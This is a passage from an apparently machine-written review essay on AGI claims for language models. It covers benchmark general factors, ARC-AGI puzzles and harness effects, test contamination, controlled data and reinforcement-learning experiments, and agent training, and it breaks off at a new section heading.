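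A general factor describes how models differ from one another, which is not what general intelligence means in the AGI debate. It leaves out anything that none of the models can do. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, and a test on which every model scores zero has no variance to explain. The factor also doesn't measure how capable the models are, and psychologists have found general factors even in dogs and orangutans. A strong general factor in language models is evidence that their skills improve together, as proponents would expect, but it can't show that GPT-4 was good enough to count as an early AGI.

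Ilić and Gignac leave open whether what they found is intelligence or achievement, meaning learned knowledge and skill. They say intelligence requires solving novel problems, and they admit that none of their 12 tests was a good measure of that. Krakauer misreports them as having chosen to call what they found achievement.

### Why the scores rise together

Release dates explain some of the pattern but not most of it. Krakauer tested the simplest explanation, that later models are better at everything because developers spent more on them, by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing what remained. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. The correction doesn't remove the effect of size, because a company can release a large and a small model on the same day, and the large one will usually do better on every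 test. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of weights had a correlation of 0.54 with general ability, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion weights.

Scores may also correlate across tasks because nearly all the models use the same kind of network and the same training task, so a change that improves prediction could improve every skill at once. Shared training data could also produce the correlation, without any central ability. Developers use overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has absorbed more of it will know more history, programming and arithmetic. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar suggestion about people in 1916, that their test scores correlate because each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them.

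Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish between these two explanations, because neither study varied the data while keeping the mechanism fixed. The shared-data explanation better supports the claim that diverse data can produce general capabilities. But a model trained on more of the internet has probably also been trained on more of the test questions, which could raise its scores without improving its general capabilities.

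Krakauer bases the "fall" in the title on a separate analysis of each period, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after that, when reasoning systems arrived. Krakauer suggests models began to specialise.

The last step, which uses only four models, is too weak to support this. To find out what chance alone would produce, Krakauer shuffled the scores at random, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models, the first component still reached 64% in one shuffle out of twenty. With four it would do so much more often, so the 64% could come from scores with no general factor at all. Krakauer says that the data cannot confirm a second factor. Saturation could also lower the first component's share. Once every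 model scores above 90% on school arithmetic, the remaining differences are mostly noise and don't correlate with scores on other tasks.

Krakauer also reports that once he removes the first component, the remaining correlations are mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as evidence that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But when all five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, which forces their average correlation to be close to −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The method would therefore produce a similar negative average without any trade-off. The positive correlations that remain, between contest mathematics and hard science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53), are more informative.

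### Contamination and how to limit it

The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the test questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a yearly competition in solving novel puzzles that publishes one set of puzzles for practice and gives official scores only on hidden sets.

Keeping test puzzles secret is no longer enough to prevent developers from training models for them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the model has practised on something close to almost any puzzle the hidden set could contain, without having seen the hidden set itself.

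The foundation believes this has happened to its first two benchmarks, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included the phrases "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The benchmark's files use these colour codes, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers, with no mention of colours or the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model had trained on a lot of such material, but it does not show how much of its score came from that training.

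The foundation's main remedy is to make the hidden tasks different in kind from the published ones. For its third benchmark, it published only 25 easy tasks and withheld 110 harder ones, whereas the second had about ten public tasks for every private one. It also refuses to report scores on the public tasks, because anyone can write a program that replays a human solution. The drawback is that outsiders can't inspect most of the test. Half of the hidden tasks are also only "semi-private", because the foundation has to send them to companies' servers to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of a leak.

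### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first of these benchmarks in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system turns a little experience into new skills. A program can become superhuman at Go through vast amounts of practice, and with enough training data a developer can produce skill at almost any known task. Chollet could agree with Chen and colleagues that slow and fast learners of chess may end up playing equally well, and still call the faster learner more intelligent.

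A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells by 30. A rule, such as "every shape falls to the bottom edge", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules rely only on ideas that people learn very early, such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but each puzzle combines several rules. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that people need about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

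| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from a few grids | Same, with several rules combined | Win a game without instructions |
| People | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 66% on average | At least 2 of 10 testers finished each game |
| Early AI score | About 20% (2020) | 3% (May 2025) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

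The foundation calls all three benchmarks fully solvable by people, meaning only that a few testers solved each task. *AI's Achilles Heel*, a Scientific American interview about the benchmark, reports that the average person among 400 testers scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2. The best models of late 2026 score far above that.

The 20% score on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 came from a program that searched by brute force through combinations of handwritten operations, and this approach dominated for the next three years. Meanwhile, developers trained language models on more and more data, with little effect on their ARC-AGI-1 scores. Scores rose only when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to write out long chains of reasoning in late 2024. According to the foundation's paper, models that answer without first reasoning still did badly on the test in March 2026. GPT-4 was one of these models, and by Chollet's standard it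 had very little of what makes intelligence general. This agrees with the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave it for on-the-spot reasoning.

This history also counts against the claim that training on a larger amount and wider variety of text is enough to reach AGI. It doesn't rule out a broader claim that counts rewarded attempts at tasks as data too.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from very low to nearly perfect in about eighteen months. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that o3 scored 3%. ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 by December 2025, and its *Results* page lists 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Small specialised systems also improved quickly. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's winner scored 91.25%. It also reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch,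 reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. That model is thousands of times smaller than a leading language model but scored almost as high as the best commercial model of a year earlier, so a moderately good score on these puzzles doesn't require broad ability.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with short games, because grids with worked examples give a solver all the relevant information at the start. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys, and sometimes a cursor for clicking on cells. The player isn't told the rules or even the aim, and has to discover them by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

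The AI's score on a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions people typically need to finish it and a is the number the AI needs, with a cap on the credit for beating people. Later levels count for more. A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%, so a score of 62.7% does not mean that a model solved 62.7% of the games.

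When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that finished only the first level of every game, with human efficiency, would have scored more than ten times as high, so the models were failing almost from the start, and the strict scoring explained only a small part of their low scores. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with software adapted to OpenAI's models. In one such run, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to win.

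The baseline is the median among people who finished a level, so it leaves out those who gave up. The comparison also starts with the first move, so it doesn't include Astra's training, which may have involved a great many games, or a human tester's years of everyday experience. The result does show that a language model can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from very few actions, which is much closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than any exam score is. It is harder to judge how unfamiliar the games were, because OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained Astra on similar ones.

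As it played, Astra noted the positions of objects and its plans in its own compact shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning changes to mechanisms of two different colours. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another to model the patrols, and a third to compare its predictions with what happened. These programs were a world model of the maze, which opponents of the 2023 argument had thought LLMs lacked. However, part of that model was in files outside the network.

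### Is the score the model's or the harness's?

With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% instead of 99.9%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. After each move, the model keeps only the notes it wrote in its reply and loses the rest of its reasoning. The adapted version uses two features that OpenAI offers to all its customers. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, shortens a long history, as Codex does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise in July at the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder puts that score at 7.8% and reports OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize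 replied that a fair comparison between companies needs the same setup for everyone.

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6.2 Astra did better in the adapted harness on its lowest reasoning setting (96.7%, according to ARC Prize) than in the standard harness on its highest (62.7%). The harness can also change which model comes first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness at 81.2%, well ahead of Astra.

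The Next Web's headline overstates the harness's contribution. The adapted harness contains no information about the games and no strategy for playing them, so the model must have worked out the rules. It also matches the human testers' conditions more closely, since they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A person who kept only a few written notes after every move would do worse too. Still, the standard score measures how well a model decides what will matter later and writes it down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only such notes.

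A harness that engineers build for particular games may not help on others. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to write harnesses for three of the public games, then tested them on games the researchers had not seen. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. Much of the intelligence behind the higher score was the researchers' own.

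Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a case in between. His system runs a compressed open-source model on a single graphics card, without internet access, and scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It uses these files to learn each game, without training on the test games. This gives some support to the claim that agents built on language models can become more general, because even a modest model learned new games when it had a good way to keep notes. But Frieder designed the system for this competition and credits its performance to many separate choices, so the result is not evidence that the same agent could manage an office or a laboratory.

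### What a full score proves

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, has a similar recent history. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated. Contamination probably doesn't explain most of this rise, because models were also solving open problems by then.

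After Astra's release, some industry leaders announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) responded with a table comparing the model's results with the many tests researchers have proposed. Its first conclusion is that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers cannot explain, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Yet it warns against crediting Astra with a proof about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced that month, because the proof came from a stronger internal model.

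The scores that Astra did earn are uneven. The society lists near-perfect results on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores aren't directly comparable, because each benchmark's designers decide how hard it is. But they show that a system can saturate a test designed to measure general ability without saturating every other test.

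ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules, definite goals and a small set of controls, whereas most real problems have none of these. The series is also meant to find tasks that people can do and AI can't, so each version becomes obsolete when AI catches up. Such a benchmark is more informative when models fail it, as they did in 2024 and 2025, because failing shows that they lack something, while passing shows only that they no longer lack that particular thing.

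According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones. The benchmark may be harder to score than to build, because experts can disagree about whether an idea is new. Mathematicians still disagree about whether the disproof of the unit distance conjecture contained a new idea, even though they could read the whole proof.

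## Experiments that change the training data or the test questions

Benchmark scores rarely show which part of a model's training produced an ability. Researchers who train their own models can vary the data and keep everything else the same, though they can usually afford this only with small models. They can't repeat the training of a commercial model such as GPT-4, but they can alter a familiar question and check whether the model still answers correctly.

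### How many tasks a network needs

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested how varied the training tasks must be before a network can learn a new one from its prompt. They used numbers instead of language. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, w, and each example pairs a random input x with an output

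y = w · x + noise.

Researchers trained a small transformer, the kind of network inside LLMs, on 128 million sequences. Each sequence contained up to 16 examples of one task, and the network predicted each output from the examples before it. The researchers kept the total number of sequences fixed and varied the number of different tasks, up to about a million.

They compared the network with two ideal methods. One averages all the training tasks, giving far more weight to those that fit the examples. The other, ridge regression, treats every possible w as a candidate. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the training tasks are lines with slopes 1 and 3, and the prompt contains points from a line with slope 2.5. Given enough points, the first method settles on 3, the closest training slope, while ridge regression approaches 2.5.

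With 64 training tasks or fewer, the network behaved like the first method and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and the effect of extra data reversed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Below that threshold, more examples of the same tasks made the network rely more on its list of training tasks, while above it they made the network better at new ones. Each time the researchers doubled the number of weights in a task, the threshold only about doubled, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. This supports the data claim, because it means that a network can learn a whole family of tasks from a sparse sample.

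The experiment also complicates Sutskever's argument that better prediction leads to more general ability. No method can predict better on the training tasks than the one with the list, so the network became general only by ending with a loss above the lowest possible. The data alone would not have favoured the general solution, so something in the network or the training procedure did.

### Tasks outside the training mixture

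The new tasks in that experiment came from the same family as the old ones. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on about a billion sequences from mixtures of two families of functions. In one mixture, half the functions used all 20 inputs and half used only two. The network identified the kind of function from the examples and predicted about as well as a network trained on that kind alone.

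A network trained on straight lines and sine waves also predicted both well. But when the researchers added a line and a wave together, its predictions became erratic unless one of the two dominated. Predictions also failed for waves with extreme frequencies, which made up only about 100 of the billion training sequences. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any built-in capacity to generalise.

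The two studies are compatible. Training on varied examples from one family let a network fill in the rest of that family, but training on two families did not enable a network to combine them. Two families is very little variety, though, and the experiment leaves open whether a network trained on many different blends could handle a new one.

There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to frontier models. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of web pages, so a threshold of 2¹⁴ tasks has no clear equivalent there. Ordinary text also routinely mixes tasks, and a single forum post may contain a translation, a calculation and an argument. The small networks had to predict each number in one go, whereas a modern model can write out intermediate steps. Size may matter too, since Chinchilla had more than 7,000 times as many weights as the network trained on lines and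 waves, and *The Magic Correlations* (2026) warns that conclusions about data mixtures from small experiments may not hold for larger models. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to bring their experiment closer to language by turning the numbers into tokens, but that network barely learned.

*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that uses language. Its questions require a model to follow a chain of relationships between people, as in "Who is the manager of Anna's sister's neighbour?" The training data mixed single facts with worked examples of such chains. The researchers kept some facts out of the worked examples, then asked questions that needed at least one of those facts. Training on both single facts and worked examples beat training on either alone in every setting shown. But the more facts the researchers kept out of the worked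 examples, the lower the best score, so the skill still depended partly on how many facts those examples covered.

### Whether code teaches anything besides code

Developers have long suspected that training on computer code improves general reasoning. Code made up 4.5% of the training data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) tested the idea in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* by training models with 374 million weights from scratch. In one series, they replaced some of the text with code and kept the total at 132 billion tokens. In the other, they added code to 132 billion tokens of text. They needed both because replacing text with code could do harm simply by reducing the amount of text.

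In one test, the models translated English sentences into logical formulas. The hard cases put familiar phrases in new positions, such as "on the mat" after the subject when the examples had it only after the object. On the simpler version, the fitted trend implies that accuracy rose by about 15 points between no code and all code when code replaced text, and by about 17 points when the researchers added code without removing text. Arithmetic also improved, peaking at 40–50% code when code replaced text. Scores fell on several tests of word structure, implied meaning and general knowledge, even when the amount of text stayed the same. Across a large set of multiple-choice tasks, code significantly helped the tasks that gained most, but the change in the average was not significant.

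Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion weights. One small model, trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of mostly text, scored 8.8% higher on reasoning in ordinary language than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. The gain is relative, like an improvement from 50 points to about 54. The same model did worse on general knowledge. A model that started with equal parts code and text, then continued on mostly text, beat the text-only model on both reasoning and knowledge. The quality of the code also mattered. Using a small set of formally verified programming problems raised the language-reasoning score by 9% compared with using only code from the web.

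Transfer from code is therefore real, but modest and limited to some tasks. *The Magic Correlations* reports mixed effects even among tests of the same skill. Models with a billion weights scored lower on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another when trained on more code, and slightly higher on a third. A general benefit should not depend so much on the format of the test.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models first on abstract, structured sequences made later training on language, code or mathematics more effective. This result fits the 2023 argument less well, because proponents had emphasised data that are projections of the real world, and these sequences describe no part of it. Some data seem to be useful for the operations a network must learn to predict them, regardless of the data's subject.

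### Procedures or stored answers

A model could answer a reasoning question by applying a method or by recalling a similar solution. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart by finding the training documents that made each answer more likely. Measuring each document's effect exactly would require retraining the model without it, which would take far too much computation for millions of documents. They instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect from how the loss changes near the trained weights. A score of 1 means the document multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7.

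They applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and ranked five million documents by influence for each question. Half the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The others needed simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

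The influential documents for mathematics questions often showed a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or equations for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the questions used different numbers.

The five million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the rest might have contained the stored answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they found answers to intermediate steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions in sampled documents that had little influence. Their results are strong evidence against simple recall on these easy tasks, but much weaker evidence of general reasoning. Documents that helped with one kind of mathematics mostly did not help with another, so the models had learned several procedures, each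 from material about the same kind of problem.

### Familiar questions with one thing changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of 2023 on 11 kinds of task, each in a usual and an altered form. One altered task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so "10" means nine. To add 27 and 62, we first add 7 and 2, which makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the answer is 100, where in base 10 it would be 89. The procedure is the one people learn at school, except that we carry at nine instead of ten.

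The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual form | Altered form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |

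Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no skill left at it. It could apply the basic idea of base 9, since it named the next number correctly 90% of the time. But much of its apparent skill at addition was specific to base 10.

However, GPT-4 was doing more than reciting, because it could adapt the procedure with help. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised its score in base 9 to 88.4%. It adapted more easily in base 8, which programmers use often, where a single example raised its score from 60.2% to 97.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. For the claim that GPT-4 is early AGI, this means it had some generality, but less than one would infer from its scores on familiar tasks.

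Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made smaller changes. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and wrote 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made some questions longer and added irrelevant details to others. In one question with an irrelevant detail, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

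| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current LLMs could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training data. The second and third columns only weakly support such a general conclusion. GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when the names and numbers changed. Chance also affects the scores because there were only 100 original questions. A model that can solve 85% of such questions could easily score anywhere from 78% to 92%.

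Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the original 25 models, all open-weight (free for anyone to download). Only eight models' scores changed by a statistically significant amount. The new questions also generally contained larger numbers, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of those cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions, arguing that somebody who truly understands a question should get every version right. That standard is reasonable for an ideal reasoner, though most people would occasionally fail it.

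The irrelevant details are a more serious problem. GPT-4o's score fell from 95% to 63% when they were added, which is far too large a drop to be chance, and Długosz and colleagues did not examine this part of the study. Most models still failed when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail.

### How newer models do on altered questions

Distracting details have since become a much smaller problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports tests on the same 100 school problems. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added distractions. The stronger models also handled most changes of wording and format.

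*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 kinds of distortion to problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%. The accuracy of some open-weight models, such as Qwen3, fell to zero on certain distortions. Nearly all models handled changes of meaning, such as substituted words, quite well. The worst failures came from scrambled or visually encoded text, where a model may fail to read the problem before it attempts any mathematics. Since two leading models lost little accuracy, Claude's loss more likely reflects how that model processes such text than a general limit of language models.

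Experts can still alter problems in ways that make models fail. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) uses competition problems with rewritten stories, irrelevant facts and edits that exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. It gives examples in which frontier models lost accuracy even though the correct answer stayed the same. Because these examples were selected, they show that such weaknesses exist but not how common they are.

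The criticism from 2023 and 2024 was therefore right about the models of that time but wrong as a prediction, because small changes to easy problems no longer make the best language models fail. The almost perfect ARC-AGI-2 scores of late 2026 are consistent with this, since each of those puzzles has its own rule. But it is also easier to train a model to handle altered school problems than to handle a kind of change that nobody has thought of yet.

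### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably, an effect often called sharpening.

Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in a fraction p of its attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a base model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, a hundred attempts will include at least one correct solution about 87% of the time. Reinforcement learning might then raise the success rate of a single attempt to 90%. Users would have a much better model, but the base model could already find the solution.

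*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that the reinforcement learning methods of that time produced no fundamentally new patterns of reasoning and that the trained models stayed within the limits of their base models. The paper suggests that better ways of exploring possible solutions, or many rounds of interaction with an environment, might change that. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion.

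Part of the dispute is about how many attempts to allow. A language model gives every token some probability, so in principle a base model could produce any proof by luck. If its chance of success on each attempt is one in a million, it needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of producing the proof, and few people would call that an ability. Reinforcement learning could never add anything, by definition, if attempts were unlimited, but raising the chance of success to one in two certainly adds something when the number of attempts is realistic.

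Experiments with controlled training data are more informative because the researchers know what the model has practised. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned to solve short problems in arithmetic where numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems, each depending on the one before. The models learned to solve these chains if their earlier training had included chains of two, but did not improve if it had included only single problems, even though they had all the separate skills. The paper notes that other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have, so the result may depend on the setting.

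*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar extension in larger models. Training on problems made of two linked parts raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the models became more reliable at longer problems. The base models may already have been able to solve those problems occasionally.

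Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University controlled every stage of training in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They found that a model could transfer its reasoning to rare contexts only if pretraining had included at least a little material about them. With the same total computation, adding a training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest unfamiliar tasks by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone. These results suggest that the later stages build on pretraining and can't replace it.

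The tasks used for reinforcement learning also need variety, because a model trained on a narrow set of tasks can gain a skill but become less general overall. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on programming improved programming but harmed mathematics. Training on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, helped with mathematics but harmed programming.

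### Variety, quantity or later training

The amount of training data alone is the weakest explanation for the gains. In the experiment with hidden weights, training a network on more examples of too few tasks made it worse at new tasks. Mirzadeh and colleagues found something similar when they trained Phi-3.5, a small language model from Microsoft, on 10,000 extra school problems, each with one added clause. The model became slightly better at problems with one added clause but worse at problems with two.

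Variety in the training data has better support, at least for small models, but it helped most when the data demonstrated methods or showed how to combine them. A dataset can cover many subjects and still contain few worked chains of reasoning. The evidence therefore supports a more specific and somewhat weaker claim than proponents made in 2023, when they expected general ability to follow from enough varied data about the world.

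Later training probably explains most of the difference between GPT-4 and the reasoning systems that followed. In the second table, o1-preview coped better than GPT-4o with longer problems and irrelevant details, which fits this explanation. But OpenAI did not disclose how the two models' data differed, and o1-preview also used more computation for each answer. The controlled experiments suggest that reinforcement learning is most effective when earlier training has supplied the parts of a skill and a few examples of how to combine them.

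On that account, variety in pretraining was necessary but not sufficient. Even if a model's own rewarded attempts count as data, someone still has to choose the tasks and provide a way to check the answers. No company has published a comparison of two frontier models that differ only in the variety of their pretraining data.

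## Experiments with agents trained on many tasks and environments

Experiments with agents test the value of variety more directly than experiments with text, because researchers can count the shops, games or databases in which an agent has practised, unlike the tasks in a collection of web pages. They train an agent in more environments, then check whether it does better at tasks it has never attempted.

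DeepMind built an early agent of this kind in 2022 called Gato, a single network that learned 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat, and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned mostly by imitation, predicting the next word, button press or arm movement in recorded examples. Its range was new, but what it learned helped little with new tasks, so it was closer to a large collection of skills than to a general ability to learn. The team kept four tasks out of the training data and then trained Gato further on demonstrations of each one. The earlier training helped with some of these tasks but not with the Atari game Boxing.

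### From recorded examples to rewards

Most agents now start from a pretrained language model, and developers often use two stages of training to teach it to act. Suppose an agent has to buy a red cotton shirt for under $30 in a simulated online shop. In the first stage, behavioural cloning, developers collect trajectories, which are complete records of people or stronger models doing such tasks. A trajectory alternates between what the shopper wrote (a short thought and an action, such as a search) and what the shop returned. The model is then trained by ordinary next-token prediction, which raises the probability of each recorded thought and action given everything before it, including the shop's replies.

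Agents trained by imitation are known to have trouble recovering from mistakes. Skilled shoppers rarely open the wrong page, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover when that happens. After one mistake, the agent may be in a situation unlike anything in its training data.

In the second stage, the agent makes its own attempts. It might try to buy the same shirt eight times, earning a reward of 1 for the right shirt and 0 otherwise. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

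advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the tokens the agent wrote in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, they have the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from them. A task is therefore useful only while the agent succeeds at some attempts and fails at others.

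The Fudan University group that wrote the 2023 survey later tested its own argument in *AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which assembled 14 environments with 89 types of task, including online shopping, household chores, word games and weather tools. The group took a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, which initially failed at almost everything, and trained it to imitate about 6,000 trajectories. The agent then attempted a larger set of instructions in four rounds. After each round, the researchers added only the fully successful attempts to the original trajectories and trained on the mixture. This method is simpler than GRPO because it ignores failures instead of making them less likely.

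The four rounds raised the agent's success rate from 66.5% to 76.5% at shopping and from 77.5% to 88% at household chores. GPT-4-Turbo, without this training, scored 15.5% and 67.5%. The variety of instructions also mattered, since the agent reached only 70% and 80.5% when it practised just on instructions from the imitation stage. But practice at shopping and chores evidently didn't make the agent good at mazes, where its score stayed at 12%. Its score at the word game Wordle also stayed at 12%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 68% at mazes and 88% at Wordle.

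*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained models by reinforcement learning without the imitation stage. Models with 7 billion weights improved by an average of 33.65 points. The best one averaged about 58.6% across five kinds of environment, ahead of models nearly ten times its size that had not had this training. The gains were largest where the rules were clear. The score rose from 1.5 to 50.5 in a science-experiment simulator, but only from about 10% to 26% on WebArena, which imitates real websites.

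Training also worked best when attempts started short and gradually got longer. Agents allowed ten turns per task from the start improved quickly and then collapsed, while those limited to five turns stopped improving early. These results are impressive for small models, but both AgentGym studies mainly tested agents in the environments where they had trained.

### When a task is really new

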